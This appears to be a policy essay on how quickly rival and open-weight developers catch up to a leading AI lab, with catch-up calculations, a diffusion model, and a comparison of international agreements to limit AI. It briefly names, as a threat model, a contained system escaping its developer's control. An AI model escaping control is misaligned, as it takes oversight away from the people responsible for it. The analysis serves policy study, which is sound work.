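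OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a close rival to Mythos Preview, in the same month, April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and counts both among the largest jumps it has seen. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill, GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview 165. OpenAI is unlikely to have learned much from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had only just shown to a few partners. So for this one strong rival, *U*, the time needed without the leader's outputs, was probably only weeks.

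Open-weight models took longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in October, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* and caution that some come from only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier compared models on short tasks and on "cyber ranges," simulated networks that a model tries to break into step by step. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint British and American tests of Moonshot's model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new ranges with stronger defenses.

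| Open-weight model | Results published | Performance | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Far below the strongest closed models | No estimate |
| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 160 on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Level with Mythos 5 on three ranges | About 5 months |

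Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is the time since closed models were at GLM-5.3's level. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 reached 162 in April. GLM-5.3 was five points short of Mythos Preview, so by this measure nobody had yet published the weights of a model as good at hacking as the one Anthropic held back in April.

That changed when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 148 days after it released Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, so on AISI's ranges open-weight models took about seven months to match the model Anthropic had held back in April. Three ranges are a small sample, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Anthropic had stronger models by then, so it still had the lead.

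Moonshot also took precautions. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive ability before publishing the weights, and Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) adds that it did this by cutting hacking data. The model still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges. So this follower did not ignore the danger, but once it had published the weights, it could no longer control how people used the model.

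### Did Mythos's outputs help them?

There is little sign that Mythos's outputs sped up these followers. Only Glasswing partners could query Mythos Preview, and when its successor went on sale as Fable, Opus 4.8 handled the cybersecurity questions instead. So a company that distilled Fable would have collected very few examples of its most advanced hacking.

The July tests of Kimi K3 fit this account. NIST reports that K3 never gained full control over what the target computer runs, the most serious kind of result, in 41 attempts. The strongest models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 could match Western models on ordinary tests because it had learned from Claude's answers, but could not match them at hacking because it had no such answers to learn from. The testers had switched off the American models'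 outer safeguards, so they saw abilities that a customer could not have copied.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but the same results have other explanations. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into programming. Fable also appeared too late for its outputs to have improved K3 much, even without the classifiers.

K3.1 Pro is harder to explain by distillation. It reached the level of Mythos 5 within about three months of K3, although Moonshot had cut hacking data from its training. The most likely cause is better general ability, because breaking into a system takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and keeping to a long plan. Fable did answer ordinary programming questions, so its outputs could have contributed indirectly. But Moonshot could also have used other companies' models or its own reinforcement learning, and nobody outside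 Moonshot knows how much each contributed.

The dates also count against a large effect. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. By the release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the lag had fallen to between 4 and 7 months. Z.ai could have had access to Fable for at most a few weeks by then, so most of that narrowing happened before the public could use any Mythos model. News of Mythos Preview may have encouraged followers, but GPT-5.5 would have encouraged them about as much that month.

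If so, the seven months mostly reflect how long open-weight developers took to improve their own models, and secrecy about Mythos probably added little to the delay. A fully open release in April might have shortened it, since followers could then have trained on the hacking answers that the classifiers later blocked, but there is no way to tell by how much.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers can download similar ones. Glasswing partners could do this from April. Other defenders received the partners' fixes, but when they asked Fable their own security questions, the classifiers sent those questions to Opus 4.8.

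## How much sooner a follower arrives: two calculations

We can't observe how 2026 would have gone with Claude Mythos fully open in April, so we have to calculate how much time a leader's outputs save a follower. The first calculation is a simple one for a single leaked method. The second uses a published model in which knowledge reaches the follower every month. Both need inputs that nobody knows well, but they show which inputs matter most.

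### What one leaked method is worth

Suppose a contained AI finds a better way of training AI, and a follower gets hold of it. If the method is worth a factor *m* in effective compute, the follower can get the same result with 1/*m* of the calculation. Without it, the follower would have had to wait for its effective compute to grow by that factor. If its effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, then

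time saved in years = ln(*m*)/ln(*g*).

The growth rate *g* combines growth in computing power with improvement in methods. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a follower that keeps its share of the market adds computing power at roughly that rate. For methods, Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold shared gain between two periods whose midpoints are 1.63 years apart, or about 3.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a *g* of about 8.5.

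A tenfold method then saves 2.30/2.14 = 1.08 years, or about 13 months. Because of the logarithm, a hundredfold method saves only twice as much. A method that cuts training time by 1 percent, as AlphaEvolve's did for Gemini, saves less than two days. A method that gives the leader a tenfold gain may give a smaller one to a follower with fewer chips, as the move to transformers did. If the follower's gain is only twofold, the method saves about 4 months.

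The answer also depends on how fast the follower was already improving:

| Source of the follower's growth | Growth per year | Saved by a tenfold method | Saved by a twofold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips and better methods | 8.5-fold | 13 months | 4 months |
| More chips, with the slower gain in methods found among major developers | 4.1-fold | 20 months | 6 months |
| Better methods only | 3.4-fold | 23 months | 7 months |
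| More chips only | 2.5-fold | 30 months | 9 months |

The slowest follower saves the most time because it would otherwise have waited longest, but it may still arrive last. If a follower with a fixed stock of chips is five years behind and saves 23 months, it is still more than three years behind.

All these figures hold only if the follower can use the method at once. If its engineers need four months to get the method working, the saving from a tenfold method falls from 13 months to 9, and a twofold method saves almost nothing. The follower must also already have the data and skilled staff, so that effective compute is all it lacks.

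The most doubtful assumption is that the follower would not have found the method itself. Suppose the follower would need 24 months to match the leader without the method and 11 months with it. If it would have found the method unaided after 18 months, it would have caught up then, so the leak saves 7 months instead of 13. If it would have found the method after 6 months, the leak saves nothing, because the follower would have had the method by month 11 anyway. Researchers outside GCHQ rediscovered its secret cryptography, which shows that a secret method can be found independently.

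The formula also treats the help as a one-time gain. A leader that rents out its AI as a research assistant instead raises its customers' growth rate. If the assistant made a follower's methods improve 20 percent faster, to use an invented figure, a follower that would have needed 24 months would need about 21.5. The saving starts small but grows with the distance the follower has to cover, and the follower gets it without learning any of the leader's secrets.

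### A follower that learns from the leader every month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this kind of continuing help. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, for an AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and reaches 1 when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower six months behind, at −0.0585. With Gan's numbers filled in, the follower's progress per month is

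0.001616 × 2<sup>*t*/12</sup> × 10<sup>*F*</sup> + *δ* × (*L* − *F*),

where *t* is the time in months, *F* is the follower's capability and *L* is the leader's.

The first term is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is 0.001616. The factor 10<sup>*F*</sup> adjusts this for the quality of the AI that helps with the work, making research ten times as productive at a capability of 1 as at 0. The factor 2<sup>*t*/12</sup> doubles research capacity every year, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples every year, but that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research.

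The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower. The follower closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, and Gan sets *δ* at 0.1063. Diffusion is therefore faster the further behind the follower is, and it stops when the follower catches up.

At the start, the follower's own research contributes 0.001616 × 10<sup>−0.0585</sup> = 0.00141 a month, and diffusion contributes 0.1063 × 0.0585 = 0.00622. Diffusion therefore accounts for 81 percent of its progress.

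Now suppose that the leader stops at 0 while the follower carries on. Running the equation forward with different values of *δ* gives these catch-up times:

| Diffusion rate | Months to catch up | Delay compared with full diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's value | 12 | None |
| Cut by a quarter | 13.3 | 1.3 months |
| Halved | 14.9 | 2.9 months |
| Zero | 20.3 | 8.3 months |

With 81 percent of its progress gone, the follower needs about 20 months. That is less than five times as long as it would otherwise need, because its research capacity keeps doubling and because diffusion helps least near the end, when there is little gap left to close. If its own research stayed at its starting speed, it would need 41 months.

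A leader that kept its contained AI's outputs secret would reduce diffusion but not end it, because Gan's *δ* covers everything that passes from the leader to the follower, including published papers, theft and staff who change jobs. Withholding all of the AI's outputs would delay the follower by about 1.3 months if they make up a quarter of *δ*, and by about three months if they make up half. Nobody has measured that share, and it could rise as AI does more of the leader's research.

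Gan did not measure *δ* either, but chose it, along with the speed of the follower's own research, to fit two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The project judged that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The 81 percent comes from the difference between those two numbers. In the model, the follower needs 12 months to cover ground that the leader covered in six because it had been keeping up mostly by copying, and copying gets harder as the gap closes. If the project had judged that the follower would catch up in six months, diffusion would be zero in the same model.

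The AI Futures Project gives a range of four to eight months for the lead. In a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, a four-month lead implies a diffusion share of 94 percent and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. No leading developer has stopped long enough to show how long catching up would take. The lags of three to five months measured for most open-weight models don't show this either, because the leaders kept advancing.

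The model is more useful for comparing policies. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter limits on chips might, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months. That delays the follower slightly more than cutting diffusion by a quarter, but less than halving it. The comparison changes if the follower depends less on the leader. Gan also considers a follower with no diffusion at all, whose own research is fast enough to keep pace. It catches a stopped leader in six months, and secrecy would not slow it.

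### How a leader stays ahead while capability spreads

In both calculations the follower is trying to reach a fixed level of capability. In practice the leader usually keeps improving, and better methods help it too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so every developer improves, including the leader.

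The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify pictures with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If training methods become 3.4 times as efficient each year and chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, costs fall by a factor of about 4.8 a year. A system that cost $1 billion to train would then cost about $9 million three years later, which many more organizations could afford. But a leader that spent $1 billion again would get 111 times as much effective compute as before.

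The same improvement therefore spreads an old capability to others and gives the leader a new one. Leaders can also widen the gap by increasing their budgets, keeping their best methods secret and designing their own chips. If a leader publishes a training method that its contained AI has found, everyone benefits in both ways and the leader's relative position may hardly change, but if it keeps the method secret, only the leader benefits.

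But keeping a lead does not prevent harm from a capability that is dangerous in itself. If a system at some fixed level could help someone make a biological weapon, the access effect will eventually bring that level within reach of careless or malicious developers, however good the leader's newest system is. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could use its stronger system for defense, as Project Glasswing later did with Mythos. They doubt that this works everywhere, because a very good system for predicting protein structures may not find a cure for a poison designed with a worse one.

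The leader also loses its advantage where there is little left to improve. By the early 2000s, for example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. More computing power barely improves the best of them, so everyone else can catch up.

### Whether the gap closes

A group at MIT has argued that this could happen much more widely. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) describes the group's original comparison of two developers. One increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, and the other, which trains "meek" models, spends $1,000 on each training run. Both benefit as hardware and methods improve. The gap between their models widens at first and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute improves the models' predictions by less.

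A rough calculation shows how long the gap between the two developers might take to close. Both start by spending $1,000 on a model. The meek developer's budget stays there, while the other's reaches $366 million by year ten. According to the brief, better methods double effective compute about every eight months and hardware doubles it about every two years, so the meek developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year and its rival's about 14-fold. Suppose that halving a model's avoidable prediction error takes 90 times as much compute, a figure from later work by the same group. The gap between the two developers' avoidable errors then peaks after a little over three years, at 24 percent of the starting error. It falls to 10 percent after ten years and about 1 percent after twenty.

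Prediction error is an odd measure of what an AI can do, though. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. The gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, because both models approach the limit. The paper calls these measures "meek". On "mighty" measures, which include the length of task a model can complete, the gap remains or keeps growing. A measure without an upper limit is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

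The gap between the same two models can narrow on one measure and widen on the other. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the expensive model always makes half as many mistakes per step as the cheap one.

| Model | Mistakes per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, early | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
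| Expensive, early | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Cheap, later | 0.02% | 99.8% | 3,465 steps |
| Expensive, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The difference between the models will grow from 35 steps to nearly 3,500, which matters to someone who wants to hand over a whole project, but someone who only needs ten-step tasks done will soon see no reason to pay for the expensive model.

For an uncontained AI, the right measure depends on the danger. If the danger is that a system could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon, it begins at a roughly fixed level of capability, which cheaper models will reach. If safety depends on the leader's system outperforming all the others, for example by defending computers faster than they can attack them, what matters is the gap between the leader and the rest, which may never close.

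Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leader's secrets could slow the spread considerably. In their framework, though, meek models still catch up on meek measures unless shared improvements stop completely. This supports the claim that others will gain a given ability eventually. It gives much less support to the claim that they will gain it too soon, because the mathematics describes the very long run, and a gap that closes after thirty years could leave ample time for safety work.

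### When enforcement becomes too expensive

Governments can try to counter the access effect by restricting who gets chips, cloud computing or models. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organization RAND, argues that such controls can weaken even if the rules stay the same. Each potential builder compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost. As hardware gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, more builders find the capability worth acquiring, including some that the government doesn't trust. The government then has to stop or watch more builders, and may run out of the means to do so.

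In Sytsma's framework, the controls fail only if several conditions hold at once, so falling costs alone are not enough. Policy can influence most of these conditions. One way to extend the controls is to find a form of enforcement whose cost rises little as the number of potential builders grows.

For example, suppose that five untrusted groups could profitably build a certain system today, that the number doubles every year, and that a government can watch 50 of them. The government would run out of capacity after about three years and four months. If it halves the cost of watching each group, it can watch 100, but that gives it only one more year. It would do much better with a control whose cost barely depends on the number of groups, such as one applied at the few factories that can make the most advanced chips.

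Export controls make a system more expensive to build, so they mainly affect groups for which building one was barely worthwhile. A very rich or determined government may go ahead regardless. Sytsma therefore treats the controls as a way to gain limited time, and recommends using that time to build defenses and to control whatever else someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm. This plan is sensible for biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory equipment. It offers less protection against an AI that acts on its own through ordinary computers, because there may be no scarce ingredient left to control.

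### Two agreements with opposite rules for research

Two recent proposals would have the United States and China control AI development together. Both involve tracking chips, but one would ban the most dangerous research and the other would share it.

The first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The coalition would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify or brings us closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the version published in July 2026, they say that this would be technically sufficient if governments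 adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and the political will for it does not yet exist.

Under a ban of this kind, a contained AI could not legally produce the outputs that help followers most. The ban would also make any leak more valuable. If methods stopped improving everywhere, a secret project could progress only by adding chips. At the 2.5-fold growth used earlier, a stolen tenfold method would then save it 30 months instead of 13. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect researchers with a new idea than a large data center, because an idea needs no building or power supply.

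The second proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, whose judgements Gan used. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The proposal would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By Gan's account, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is transparent.

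Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, and sums up the case for openness as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." If outsiders can see how companies train their systems, they can identify dangerous practices and press the companies to stop. Companies could not hide risky methods as trade secrets, and would have to share good safety methods. This is close to Bostrom's point that openness can help outsiders make a system safer, but the plan calls for much more openness than most companies would choose.

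But a secret project could read the research too. If a contained AI found a tenfold better training method, Plan A would give it to everyone, including anyone planning to cheat. The plan accepts this and relies mainly on chips to keep secret projects behind. It also tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs in monitored data centers, because a project hiding from inspectors cannot easily copy those.

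Gan's model suggests that this gets harder during a long pause. Suppose that both countries stop with the follower still six months behind, and the follower then resumes in secret. If it resumes at once, it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its compute has kept growing even though its AI has not improved. After five years, the same equation gives little more than one month. That assumes the secret project's compute has kept doubling every six months, which inspectors would be trying to prevent. Shared research could leave even less time. If it made the two countries equally capable before the pause, whichever one cheated would be ahead immediately.
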